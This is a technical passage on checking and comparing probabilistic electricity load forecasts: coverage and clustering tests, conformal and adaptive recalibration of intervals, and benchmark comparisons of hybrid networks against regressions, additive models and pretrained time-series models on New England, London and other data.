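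The histogram can reveal a bias that a coverage count does not show. If all of a year's misses were above the upper limit, the number of misses could still be right even though the forecast was consistently too low. But a year of daily data gives only a rough histogram. With ten bars and 365 independent days, each bar should contain 36 or 37 days, and chance alone can move that count between about 25 and 48. The bars vary more if errors persist from one day to the next.

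A flat histogram is necessary for a good forecast but not sufficient. All four of Gneiting and colleagues' simulated forecasters produced nearly flat histograms, though not all of them forecast well. It also helps to draw a separate histogram for each season.

Baviera and Manzoni publish no coverage figures for RNN(p), but their quantile plot, discussed earlier with the choice of a Gaussian output, contains similar information to a PIT histogram. If a forecast had the same spread in MWh at every hour, its lowest possible NLL would be the log of its root mean square error plus 1.42. This is 7.50 for the three-lag New England model, against an actual NLL of 7.39, and 6.25 for London, against an actual NLL of 6.17. The predicted spreads therefore do better than the best constant spread chosen in hindsight, though part of the gain comes from modelling demand in logs.

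### Counting the misses

A test can show whether the number of misses is further from the expected number than chance would explain. The usual choice is Paul Kupiec's test from 1995, which banks adopted for checking their risk models. With $m$ misses in $n$ days, a stated miss rate $p$ and an observed rate $\hat p=m/n$, the statistic is

$$LR_{UC} = -2\ln\frac{p^{m}(1-p)^{n-m}}{\hat p^{\,m}(1-\hat p)^{n-m}}$$

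A likelihood-ratio test checks whether outcomes fall outside the forecast intervals at the stated rate. It compares the likelihood of these misses under the stated rate with their likelihood under the observed rate. If the stated rate is right and the misses are independent, the test statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

With known weather, NAX's 95% intervals missed 15 days in 2012. For 365 days, the two log-likelihoods are

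$$15\ln 0.05+350\ln 0.95=-62.89, \qquad 15\ln\tfrac{15}{365}+350\ln\tfrac{350}{365}=-62.57$$

and twice the difference is 0.65. Azzone and Baviera report 0.63, which is what the formula gives for 364 days. Either way NAX passes easily. The 22 misses with simulated weather would pass too, with a statistic of 0.76.

However, passing the test is only weak evidence that the coverage is right. Over 365 days, an interval passes with anywhere from 11 to 26 misses, or coverage between 92.9% and 97.0%. If the true coverage were 93%, the test would fail to detect the problem more than half the time. The test also treats misses above and below the interval alike. A planner worried about shortages should count the misses above the upper limit, where about nine a year are expected.

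### Do the misses cluster?

Fifteen misses scattered over a year are less troublesome than fifteen in a row. Peter Christoffersen's conditional coverage test of 1998 compares the chance of a miss after a miss with the chance of a miss after a hit. Let $n_{MH}$ be the number of times a miss precedes a hit, and define $n_{MM}$, $n_{HM}$ and $n_{HH}$ in the same way. Let $\hat p_M$ be the share of misses followed by another miss, and $\hat p_H$ the share of hits followed by a miss. Then

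$$LR_{CC} = -2\ln\frac{p^{\,n_{HM}+n_{MM}}\,(1-p)^{n_{HH}+n_{MH}}}{\hat p_H^{\,n_{HM}}(1-\hat p_H)^{n_{HH}}\;\hat p_M^{\,n_{MM}}(1-\hat p_M)^{n_{MH}}}$$

The limit at the 5% level is 5.99. A model can fail because it has the wrong number of misses, because the misses cluster, or for both reasons.

All four models in Azzone and Baviera's comparison passed the first test and failed the second. The paper reports the test statistics and NAX's 15 misses, but none of the other counts. The table fills in the missing counts with values that reproduce the reported statistics to two decimals.

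| Model | Kupiec (limit 3.84) | Conditional (limit 5.99) | Misses | Misses followed by a miss | Hits followed by a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | 1.76 | 27.28 | 13 | 6 of 13 | 7 of 351 |
| ARX | 1.76 | 27.28 | 13 | 6 of 13 | 7 of 351 |
| GPX | 3.08 | 13.86 | 26 | 7 of 26 | 19 of 338 |
| NAX | 0.63 | 22.84 | 15 | 6 of 14 | 9 of 349 |

NAX's fifteenth miss seems to have fallen on the last day of the year, so there is no next day to count. The chance of a miss was 43% the day after a miss and 2.6% the day after a hit, so almost all of NAX's statistic comes from clustering. GPX has the lowest conditional statistic of the four but the most misses, at 7.1% of days.

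The clustering shows that the network has not removed all the autocorrelation from the residuals. If the scaled errors were normally distributed and followed a first-order autoregression, a 43% chance of a repeated miss would imply a correlation of about 0.8 between neighbouring days. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only 14 cases, but a correlation that large would greatly widen the interval for a monthly total.

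Failing Christoffersen's test doesn't prove that the daily densities are wrong. The test suits forecasts issued each day for the next, where a forecaster who has just missed can widen the following interval, but a year-ahead forecaster can't make that adjustment. Gneiting and colleagues point out that ideal forecasts made $k$ steps ahead can have PIT values that depend on each other over up to $k-1$ steps. For a forecast issued in December, clusters of misses the following autumn are therefore compatible with ideal densities. A strike or a slow change in the economy can move demand away from its usual pattern for weeks, and nobody could have known the dates in advance.

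Clusters that recur in the same season are different, because the forecaster does know the season in advance. Azzone and Baviera write that NAX's misses cluster only in spring and autumn and are spread regularly in summer and winter. They treat this as reassuring, since summer and winter matter most to planners. It may also mean that the predicted spread is too small in the mild months, perhaps because the heating season starts and ends on different dates each year. One year of data isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but counting the misses by season across all five test years would help.

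Clustering also weakens the Kupiec result. If misses are independent, a correct 95% interval misses about 18 days on average, with a standard deviation of about four. If misses cluster as strongly as NAX's do, the standard deviation is more than six, so a count of 15 is even weaker evidence of the true coverage.

### What the English data show about GPX

The evidence on GPX's intervals in North-East England is less clear, because two versions of the paper differ and figures within one of them conflict. In the April 2022 preprint, Baviera and Messuti write that demand fell outside the 95% interval on only 15 days, a coverage of 95.89%, but their table gives a coverage of 91.0%, or about 33 days outside the interval.

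| Stated level | Coverage in the preprint's table | Implied misses in 365 days | Kupiec statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 53 | 7.4 |
| 95% | 91.0% | 33 | 10.2 |
| 99% | 98.4% | 6 | 1.28 |

The last column follows from the implied counts, and only the 99% interval passes. The journal version, published online in 2023, omits the sentence about 15 days and the table, and shows coverage only in a plot. It reports formal tests only for the 99% interval, with a Kupiec statistic of 1.280 and a conditional statistic of 1.494. Six misses, with no two on neighbouring days, give exactly these values, so the published test supports the table's last row.

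This makes the table more credible than the sentence, whose count of 15 happens to match NAX's result for New England. If the table is right, GPX's intervals were too narrow at the two levels planners use most often, and Baviera and Messuti's conclusion that GPX is reliable depends on a level at which a correct forecast would average fewer than four misses a year. GPX was still much better calibrated than the regression and ARX, whose 95% intervals covered 86.0% and 84.9% in the same table.

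### Is a difference in scores real?

One model may have a lower average score than another by luck. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano's test of 1995 starts from the daily difference in scores, $d_t = S_t^A - S_t^B$, and divides its mean by a standard error that allows for autocorrelation:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/n}}, \qquad \hat V=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\gamma_k$$

$\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ days apart. In a long series, values outside ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

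Suppose the mean difference in CRPS is 0.5 GWh and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 3 GWh. If the days were independent, the test statistic over a year would be 3.2. If differences on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.7, and the correlation fades geometrically as the days get further apart, the statistic falls to 1.3, which is not significant.

The test is also less reliable for year-ahead forecasts, because all 365 differences come from one issue date and share the same error in the trend. Separate years are better evidence, but there are few of them. In New England, NAX's APL is on average 0.63 GWh lower than GPX's over five test years. The yearly gaps vary so much that the $t$-statistic is only about 1.8, below the 2.8 needed for significance with five years.

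The Milan papers report no Diebold–Mariano test, and Baviera and Manzoni's standard errors reflect only the random starting weights.

### Rescaling the spread on held-out data

The simplest repair for intervals that are too narrow is to multiply every predicted standard deviation by the same factor. On a held-out year of $n$ days, the factor that maximizes the Gaussian likelihood is

$$c=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\frac{r_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right)^2}$$

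If $c$ is 1.2, a predicted 0.03 becomes 0.036. The intervals keep their seasonal pattern of widening and narrowing, and the forecast's median doesn't change. For GPX in England, the preprint's table implies that the 90% and 95% intervals should have been about 13% and 16% wider, if the errors were normally distributed.

Conformal prediction doesn't need that assumption. In its split form, the forecaster calculates the absolute scaled error $|r_t-\mu_t|/\sigma_t$ for each held-out day and sorts the results. With 365 days and a target of 95%, the 348th smallest value replaces 1.96. If that value is 2.3, the new interval extends 2.3 predicted standard deviations either side of the mean. The intervals are guaranteed to have at least 95% coverage on average, whatever the shape of the errors, provided that the held-out and future errors are exchangeable. Errors are exchangeable if shuffling their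 order leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

Demand errors aren't exchangeable, since they persist and their size changes over the years, but the method often works well anyway. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) describes an early application by Kath and Ziel, who also divided each error by a local estimate of uncertainty. Their nominal 90% intervals contained between 89.5% and 90.3% of electricity prices, compared with 80.9% for a method based on quantile regression. Their intervals were also wider.

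The held-out errors have to come from forecasts at the same horizon as the one being calibrated. *pyconformal* (2026) tests a popular forecasting library's conformal intervals on electricity demand in Victoria, Australia. By default the library calibrates on two past windows, and its nominal 90% intervals covered 64.7% of the actual values. Calibrating each horizon separately, on all the errors known at the time, restored coverage to the nominal level. This took at most a tenth of a second for the whole series and needed no adaptive method.

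Year-ahead forecasts are hard to check because each issue date supplies only one error for each horizon. For example, a forecaster could refit the hybrid at the start of every month over five past years and collect 60 errors for the 200th day ahead. The models train fast enough for this, but the forecast periods overlap heavily, so the 60 errors contain far less information than 60 independent ones would. The errors should also come from unknown-weather forecasts if the planner will use those.

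Coverage can drift even with frequent recalibration. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) puts 90% intervals around the day-ahead load forecasts of New York's grid operator. It fixes the design on data for 2005–2013, then applies it once to 111,010 hours from January 2014 to August 2026. With one of the methods, yearly coverage ranged from 83.3% in 2016 to 93.4% in 2019. A factor estimated on a single held-out year of daily demand is unlikely to be more stable.

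A single factor also can't correct errors that depend on the season or hour. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares two ways to adjust the intervals of renewable generation forecasts. A standard conformal method widened them by almost the same amount at every hour. A method that gives more weight to past errors from similar conditions often narrowed the already wide midday intervals and kept the target coverage. The equivalent for NAX would be a separate factor for spring and autumn, but estimating it would take several held-out years because a single season has only about 91 days and four or five expected misses.

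### Adaptive intervals

When new demand data arrive every day, the forecaster can adjust the intervals continuously. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes the miss rate $\alpha_t$ used to build the next interval:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-e_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $e_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly $\alpha_t$ adjusts. With a target of 5% and $\gamma=0.02$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.019, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.001. Over a long period the average miss rate approaches the target, even if the distribution of the forecast errors changes.

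The rule can also produce infinitely wide intervals, which are useless. Starting from 0.05, three misses in a row take $\alpha_t$ below zero, and only an infinitely wide interval has a miss rate of zero or less. In *conformalForecast* (2026), an adaptive method issued at least one such interval for electricity prices in four of Australia's five market regions, so its average width there was infinite. The method with the narrowest average intervals kept its coverage close to 90% but didn't always have the best Winkler score, presumably because its misses were larger.

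Newer versions control the width better. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) starts from a feedback controller that adjusts the interval using recent and accumulated misses. For all four forecasting models tested on electricity demand in Ordos, China, combining several of these controllers gave narrower intervals than using one, and coverage stayed close to 90%.

Intervals can have good average coverage and still miss several outcomes in a row. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) tested six adaptive methods on 2,000 half-hourly observations of demand in New South Wales. The methods covered between 92.7% and 95.0% of outcomes, but their longest runs of consecutive misses ranged from one to seven, and one method again had an infinite average width. The best method can also change over time. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained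 Conformal Model Selection* (2026) repeatedly selects among such methods as data arrive. For electricity load, one candidate dropped out of the selected set and later returned.

These adaptive methods, like the updating models used during the lockdowns, suit a planner who revises the forecast during the year. For a contract signed in December, the planner must rely on the errors of earlier year-ahead forecasts, and the New England data provide only a few years of them.

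## Comparing the hybrid with simpler forecasters

A hybrid takes more work to build than a regression, so it is worth building only if it forecasts noticeably better. How much better it looks depends heavily on the forecaster it is compared with. The table lists ten forecasters for comparison, roughly from simplest to most complex.

| Rival | How it forecasts | What the hybrid's lead over it measures |
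|---|---|---|
| Calendar average | mean of past demand for the same month, weekday and hour | weather and trend together |
| Regression alone | the baseline with a fixed spread | everything the network adds |
| ARX | adds a straight-line temperature effect and persistence | curvature, lasting weather effects, varying spread |
| "Vanilla" regression | temperature curves that change with month and hour | lasting weather effects, varying spread |
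| Additive model | smooth curves for season, temperature and past temperature | whether the job needs a network at all |
| Quantile regression | a separate equation for each percentile | the Gaussian shape |
| GPX | a Gaussian process on the residuals | a network against another flexible method |
| Boosted trees | a sum of many small decision trees | the network's memory |
| LSTM or Transformer | a larger network | the small design |
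| Pretrained model | a network trained beforehand on many other series | training on local data only |

These interpretations hold only if both models get the same training data, weather data and tuning. Neither of the two main papers includes a plain regression or an additive model, the simplest models that can fit a U-shaped response to temperature.

### NAX on daily demand

Azzone and Baviera compared NAX with ARX, GPX and the regression alone on New England's daily demand in 2012. The last three models in the table used the true temperatures.

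| Model | Root mean square error | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | 26.69 GWh | 6.00% |
| ARX | 26.13 GWh | 5.80% |
| GPX | 10.74 GWh | 2.50% |
| NAX | 8.10 GWh | 1.74% |

NAX's percentage error was 70% lower than ARX's and 30% lower than GPX's. But GPX, which has no neural network, achieved 85% of NAX's reduction in root mean square error relative to ARX. Most of the improvement over ARX therefore came from a flexible response to weather, which both GPX and NAX can provide.

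The test years from 2013 to 2016 make the lead over GPX look less secure. These are the average pinball losses (APL), again with known weather:

| Test year | GPX | NAX | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3.04 GWh | 2.15 GWh | NAX, by 29% |
| 2013 | 2.82 GWh | 2.76 GWh | NAX, by 2% |
| 2014 | 2.95 GWh | 2.49 GWh | NAX, by 16% |
| 2015 | 2.93 GWh | 3.05 GWh | GPX, by 4% |
| 2016 | 3.94 GWh | 2.07 GWh | NAX, by 47% |

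Over the five years, NAX's loss was on average 20% lower than GPX's. More than half of that gap comes from 2016, when, for unclear reasons, GPX had its worst year and NAX its best. Without 2016, the average gap falls from 0.63 to 0.32 GWh. GPX's loss was also steadier than NAX's from 2012 to 2015.

The way NAX was trained may explain why it did worse than GPX in 2015, since Manzoni's revised version of NAX had a lower percentage error than GPX that year (2.06% against 2.41%).

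### RNN(p) on hourly demand

Baviera and Manzoni compared RNN(p) with seven other forecasters. One of them, the calendar average, uses the mean and standard deviation of past load for each combination of month, weekday and hour. SARIMAX is a linear model with an extra autoregressive term at 24 hours, and LightGBM is a program for boosted trees. All except the calendar average used the same weather and calendar variables as RNN(p). The table gives the APL in MWh for forecasts made with known weather, with standard errors over ten training runs.

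| Model | New England 2012 | New England 2013 | New England 2014 | London 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar average | 339.5 | 330.0 | 317.8 | 72.3 |
| ARX | 281.3 | 275.7 | 280.4 | 58.4 |
| SARIMAX | 267.6 | 270.7 | 267.9 | 66.0 |
| LightGBM | 145.8 ± 0.3 | 171.9 ± 1.0 | 156.4 ± 0.6 | 36.7 ± 0.1 |
| Feedforward network | 141.8 ± 2.1 | 148.6 ± 2.3 | 154.6 ± 3.0 | 37.7 ± 0.8 |
| LSTM | 118.8 ± 2.5 | 119.4 ± 2.7 | 129.2 ± 2.3 | 36.1 ± 0.6 |
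| Transformer | 119.1 ± 2.0 | 120.0 ± 1.9 | 124.9 ± 2.3 | 36.0 ± 0.6 |
| RNN(p), lag 1 | 122.1 ± 1.0 | 123.4 ± 0.6 | 126.4 ± 1.3 | 36.4 ± 1.6 |
| RNN(p), lags 1, 2 and 24 | 111.6 ± 1.0 | 115.1 ± 0.6 | 118.6 ± 0.8 | 33.6 ± 0.4 |

The three-lag RNN(p) had the lowest loss, percentage error, root mean square error and negative log-likelihood in all four tests. Its lead over the better of the two large networks was 3.6% to 6.5%. In 2013, the gap between it and the LSTM was only about 1.5 times the gap's standard error, so that result alone could be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the ranking was the same in three New England years and in London.

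The ranking of the other models depends on the score. In London, LightGBM had the second-lowest root mean square error, 132 MWh, behind the three-lag RNN(p) at 125 MWh and well ahead of the Transformer at 140 MWh. In New England in 2012, LightGBM also had a lower root mean square error than the feedforward network, 547 MWh against 564 MWh, despite its higher pinball loss. Baviera and Manzoni list the same LightGBM settings for both regions, so a search for better settings might have improved its forecasts. They also don't explain how the trees, which normally predict a single value, produced a spread.

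The tables don't include results for the 24 hourly regressions without the network, so they don't show exactly how much the network adds. The nearest substitute is the calendar average, but it has no trend.

Baviera and Manzoni also estimate that, at an imbalance price of £50 per MWh, cutting London's forecast error by one percentage point saves roughly £15 million a year. Replacing ARX or SARIMAX with RNN(p) would then save tens of millions. By the same formula, replacing the LSTM would save only about £2.3 million, because its percentage error differs from RNN(p)'s by 0.16 points.

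Both amounts are doubtful. Suppliers can update their forecasts with recent demand until shortly before delivery, so the errors that cause imbalance charges differ from those of a year-long forecast made with perfect knowledge of the weather.

### Curvature or a network?

ARX and SARIMAX are linear in temperature, so their worse results in New England mainly show that the response to temperature is curved, which a forecaster could see from a scatter plot.

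LightGBM gives a rough idea of how much flexibility alone improves the forecasts, because it can fit a nonlinear response to temperature but takes no inputs from earlier hours. It closed 80% of the gap in APL between ARX and the three-lag RNN(p) in 2012, 65% in 2013, 77% in 2014 and 88% in London. Some of that improvement comes from other patterns that trees can learn, such as a daily cycle that changes with the season.

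RNN(p) still had a lower loss than LightGBM, by 8% in London and 23% to 33% in New England. The difference could come from the network's memory, its smoother response or the separate regression for each hour.

A regression that fits curves might come closer to the hybrid's accuracy. In the Italian study by Bashiri Behmiri and colleagues, the best regression using true temperatures was only 2% less accurate than the best network when forecasting six months ahead, although demand responds less to temperature in Italy than in New England.

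The standard regression of this type is Tao Hong's vanilla model, the benchmark in several forecasting competitions. In the form that Zimmermann and Ziel give, it can be written as

$$D_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + u_{m(t)} + v_{w(t)} + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\big(a_k + b_{k,m(t)} + c_{k,h(t)}\big)\,T_t^{\,k} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $T_t$ is temperature, $m(t)$ is the month, $h(t)$ is the hour of the day and $w(t)$ is the hour of the week. The sum is a cubic temperature curve whose shape changes with the month and the hour. With one month and one hour as reference categories, the model has 285 coefficients, about as many as the 262 weights in the three-lag RNN(p) for New England. Least squares estimates the regression coefficients in one step, with no random starts and few settings to choose.

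The vanilla model gives a single value, but forecasters can build a distribution from it. *Lasso estimation for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting* (2016) reports that two of the top eight teams in the 2014 competition ran such models on the temperatures of past years. Ten years of temperatures give ten possible loads for every hour. The spread of those loads reflects only uncertainty about the weather, so the forecaster still has to add the model's own error.

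### Additive models on equal terms

An additive model replaces the fixed cubic with curves whose shape comes from the data. Each curve is a weighted sum of short overlapping pieces, and a penalty on sharp bends keeps it smooth. Zimmermann and Ziel's model adds these curves for the hour, the week, the year, holidays and temperature.

It can also include the lasting effect of weather without any feedback. Zimmermann and Ziel use two smoothed temperatures,

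$$\tilde T_t = \alpha T_t + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde T_{t-1}$$

with $\alpha = 1/24$ for one and $1/336$ for the other. If the temperature rises by ten degrees and stays there, the faster one has risen by 6.4 degrees after a day and the slower one by 0.7. The pair can therefore distinguish the first hot day from the tenth. An additive model with these inputs would be a direct test of whether RNN(p) needs its feedback.

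No published study has run that test on the New England or London series, but Amara-Ouali, Fasiolo and colleagues (2021), in *Daily peak electrical load forecasting with a multi-resolution approach*, compared additive models and neural networks on closely matched inputs. They forecast Britain's daily peak demand using observed temperatures and the previous day's load. They tried half-hourly inputs, daily summaries, and a mixture of the two. These are the percentage errors of the best model of each type for the year to June 2016:

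| Inputs | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hourly, with the day's peak taken from the forecast | 2.43% | 1.47% |
| Daily summaries, such as maximum temperature | 1.92% | 2.11% |
| Half-hourly and daily inputs combined | 1.41% | 1.56% |

The best additive model and the best network performed almost equally well. The form of the inputs made a much larger difference, with the additive model's error falling by 42% between the first row and the last. Networks would have looked far better in a comparison that used only half-hourly inputs, while the additive model would have looked better in one that used only daily summaries.

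The multi-resolution network also needed more data than the additive models with the same inputs. Its errors were very large when it had only about a year of training data. They then fell quickly, but the additive models were accurate much sooner. This matters for daily hybrids, which often have only two or three years of records, but NAX is far smaller than the multi-resolution network and may need less data.

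### Did the rival networks get deseasonalised data?

Baviera and Manzoni don't state whether they trained the LSTM and Transformer on the residuals of the 24 hourly regressions, as they did with RNN(p), or on the raw series, so it is unclear how to interpret the comparison.

On the raw series, the three-lag RNN(p) had an APL of 126.3 MWh for 2012, about 6% higher than the LSTM's and the Transformer's. Its percentage error was also higher, at 2.83% against 2.18% and 2.19%.

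If the large networks were given the residuals, the comparison was fair, and RNN(p) led because of its small recurrent design. If they were given the raw series, RNN(p) was the weaker network on equal data and led because of its regression. The LSTM might then have won if the same regression had been applied first. In that case, the result would still support removing the season first, but not the claim that RNN(p) is a better network than an LSTM.

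The difference in size is more certain. An LSTM with 15 units and 17 inputs has about 2,000 weights, nearly eight times as many as the three-lag RNN(p). A small network that forecasts as well as a larger one is useful, particularly when an engineer has to maintain it.

### A year ahead with unknown weather

Zimmermann and Ziel's year-ahead forecasts were a harder test because they relied on temperatures from a model that predicts little more than the normal seasonal pattern. Their errors therefore can't be compared with RNN(p)'s scores, which came from forecasts made with known weather. The table gives mean absolute errors in GW for three of the 24 countries.

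| Forecaster | Germany | France | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last week | 5.635 | 11.499 | 0.564 |
| Repeat the last year | 3.339 | 4.536 | 0.326 |
| Mean for each hour of the week, with an autoregression | 4.160 | 8.750 | 0.407 |
| Vanilla regression without temperature | 7.978 | 8.193 | 0.605 |
| Vanilla regression with smoothed temperatures | 7.684 | 5.603 | 0.564 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 2.766 | 3.744 | 0.274 |
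| Additive model | 2.324 | 3.761 | 0.296 |

The additive model was 16% more accurate than the network in Germany, level with it in France and 8% less accurate in Hungary. The network had the lower error in six of the twelve countries from Austria to Italy in alphabetical order. Zimmermann and Ziel conclude that their best additive model beat the network in every country, but they compare the network with the best of several versions, chosen after the results were known, and a forecaster has to choose a version beforehand.

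This network forecasts load directly from smoothed temperatures, the calendar and holidays, without first fitting a regression, so it is not a hybrid. The results show that an additive model and a small network perform similarly when forecasting a year ahead, but they do not show whether a hybrid would beat both.

The vanilla model's scores look suspicious. At long horizons, the forecast in the table's third row is the average load for each hour of the week. The vanilla model without temperature also has a level for each hour of the week, plus a month effect and a trend, yet its error in Germany was almost twice as high. Its straight-line trend may have been badly wrong, or the software may have treated months, weekdays and hours as ordinary numbers instead of categories. Zimmermann and Ziel cite other studies that found the model weak, but these figures are poor evidence of how a vanilla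 regression would compare with NAX.

Adding temperature reduced the additive model's error by 5% in Germany and 15% in France, even though the future temperatures it used were close to seasonal averages. One likely reason is that observed temperatures explain unusual winters in the training years, so those winters distort the seasonal curve less. A hybrid whose regression uses only calendar variables does not get this benefit.

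Zimmermann and Ziel also compare their year-ahead errors with those of grid operators' day-ahead forecasts. The German operators' error was 2.089 GW, not far below the additive model's. In France, where electric heating makes demand sensitive to cold, the operator's error was 0.948 GW, about a quarter of the additive model's. In Estonia the operator did worse than the year-ahead model, probably more because its day-ahead forecast was poor than because the year-ahead one was exceptional.

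### A strong competition entry without future temperatures

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2017 (GEFCom2017) made the New England data a common benchmark. In its qualifying match, about 100 teams forecast future demand in real time. For January's load, the latest available data were from November. *Quantile Regression for Qualifying Match of GEFCom2017 Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (Ziel, 2018) describes an entry that used no temperature forecast and came second in the track that allowed any data and fourth in the track that restricted the data.

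Ziel's method also begins by separating the trend from the rest of log load. A regression on the calendar and temperature leaves residuals, and their moving average over a year is the trend. After subtracting it, Ziel fits a separate quantile regression for each hour and each of nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. Each regression has 46 coefficients, all for the calendar:

- seven set a level for each day of the week
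- 28 let the weekly pattern change over the year
- eleven describe the yearly curve

The model ignores public holidays and recent demand. It also makes no Gaussian assumption, because each percentile has its own equation.

Unlike NAX, the method includes some uncertainty about the trend. Ziel collects past changes in the trend over the same horizon and adds their percentiles to those of the seasonal forecast. Over two months this makes little difference, because the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is about 0.1 in log load for the seasonal part and less than 0.008 for the trend. Ziel admits that adding percentiles is theoretically sloppy, but it improved the scores in tests before the competition.

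For the whole region, the method's pinball loss was 1.4% to 11.2% lower than the vanilla benchmark's across the six tasks. With the smaller zones included, the method beat the benchmark in 54 of 60 cases. The benchmark was therefore a reasonable forecaster here.

Ziel's loss of 358 MW for January can't be meaningfully compared with RNN(p)'s 111.6 MWh, even though the region is the same. Ziel's teams had no future temperatures, and Ziel's test covered different years and averaged the score over nine percentiles instead of 99.

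The entry's success suggests that temperature adds little to a forecast one or two months ahead, as Ziel argues. The entry is also a benchmark that a version of NAX that isn't given the future weather should have to beat, although its success doesn't show that a hybrid would have done worse under the same rules.

### Two other tests of hybrids

*A Hybrid Model for Forecasting Short-Term Electricity Demand* compares its hybrid, HYENA, with the vanilla regression and other models. For UK demand one day ahead, HYENA had an average error of 3.33%, compared with 6.59% for the vanilla regression. The best of the other models, an LSTM that compresses its inputs before forecasting, had an average error of 4.21%.

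HYENA beats the vanilla model by a large margin, but the test covers only the 45 days from 1 January to 14 February 2020, with no summer data, and evaluates only point forecasts. HYENA also used solar radiation and the installed capacity of wind and solar power, which the standard vanilla regression lacks, so the LSTM is the fairer baseline for judging the hybrid design.

The paper's abstract also reports reductions of 16% in percentage error and 10% in root mean square error compared with the best benchmark, but its results table implies about 21% for both. Two other forecasters, SARIMA and SARIMAX, had errors near 10%, but they trained on rolling windows of only 30 days, so they could not learn the yearly season.

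Unlike NAX, HYENA fits the regression on 2014–2016 and trains the network on the regression's errors in 2017–2019. This split is worth copying because the network then also learns from the errors made by extending the trend past the years used to fit it.

Lee and Cho's Korean study is less favourable to hybrids. They trained their models on daily peaks from 2014 to 2018 and tested them on data from 1 January to 19 October 2019, using each day's forecast as an input for the next day's.

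| Model | Percentage error | Root mean square error | Forecast for the day of the highest peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMAX | 5.42% | 4,299 MW | 83,356 MW |
| LSTM | 2.99% | 3,107 MW | 89,800 MW |
| SARIMAX with LSTM | 3.47% | 3,093 MW | 84,811 MW |
| Korea Power Exchange's model | 4.37% | 3,531 MW | 83,440 MW |

The LSTM had the lower percentage error, and the hybrid had a slightly lower root mean square error. The year's peak, 91,300 MW, came on 13 August. The LSTM's forecast for that day was 1.6% too low, and the hybrid's was 7.1% too low. A single day is weak evidence, but grid operators hold reserves for days like this.

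This study also weakens the argument that ARX and SARIMAX forecast worse only because they miss the curved relationship between temperature and load. Lee and Cho gave their models squared temperatures as well as heating and cooling degree days, which measure how far the temperature is below 18 °C or above 24 °C, but SARIMAX still did much worse than the LSTM. This may be partly because SARIMAX models day-to-day changes in load, and errors in those changes can accumulate over nine months. A regression with a fixed baseline avoids that problem.

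### Pretrained models

Pretrained time-series models are the newest alternatives to the hybrid. They are trained on a large collection of series and can then forecast a new one without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) describes two well-known designs. TimesFM was trained on 100 billion time points and processes a series in short patches. The original Chronos converts values into tokens, as a language model does with text, and samples many possible continuations. Those samples form a predictive distribution, and because each is a whole path, a planner could also add up the values within each one to get a distribution of monthly totals.

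*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) compares the day-ahead load forecasts of four pretrained models with those of four networks trained for the task. Chronos-2, a pretrained model that can use weather and calendar inputs, performed best both zero-shot and after extra training on the task. TimesNet, one of the networks without pretraining, was more robust when the weather and other inputs were very uncertain.

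That is a strong result for short-term forecasting, and Chronos-2 is worth trying early in a new day-ahead project. Year-ahead forecasting differs because recent demand matters much less and the weather inputs are as uncertain as they can be. Baviera and Manzoni's comparison includes no pretrained model, so it is unknown whether one would beat a hybrid at this horizon.

The size of any reported gain also depends on the reference forecast. *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (2026) examines this effect for electricity load. The effect is large in Zimmermann and Ziel's German results, where the same network forecasts had an error 51% lower than that of repeating the last week, but only 17% lower than that of repeating the last year.

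### A minimum fair test

A test that could settle whether the hybrid is worth using would need the following steps.

1. Fix the series, issue dates, training years and inputs before running any model. If one model has a memory of past weather, give the others smoothed or lagged temperatures.

2. Include a calendar average, the regression alone with a separate spread for each month, an additive model with temperature curves, boosted trees, GPX if the series is daily, and a large or pretrained network. Run the trees and networks on both the raw series and the regression's residuals. The additive model also needs a spread that can vary with season and weather, or the hybrid will win on density scores for that reason alone.

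3. Tune every model on the same validation years with a similar amount of effort. For a pretrained model, check that its training data didn't include the test series, since the New England and London data are public.

4. Run the whole comparison once with known weather and once with simulated weather, and keep the two rankings apart. A planner who has to decide in December needs the second.

5. Refit the models for each of several test years. If the gap between NAX and GPX stayed at its five-year average and continued to vary as much from year to year, it would take nine test years to reach significance at the 5% level.

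6. Report the pinball loss by season and at the 95th and 99th percentiles, together with coverage and interval width. Train each network from at least ten random starts.

7. Estimate the uncertainty of the scores within each year. Amara-Ouali and colleagues do this by drawing whole weeks at random from the test year, with repeats, until they have a new year of the same length. Repeating the draw many times shows how much a score depends on particular weeks. For a comparison of two models, the draws should use the same weeks for both.

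8. Publish the forecasts as well as the scores, so that others can add a rival later without rebuilding the rest.

The comparison would take little computing time. At the speed Baviera and Manzoni report, training the three-lag RNN(p) from ten starts in each of five test years would take at most nine hours on a laptop. Zimmermann and Ziel's additive model takes only seconds per fit.
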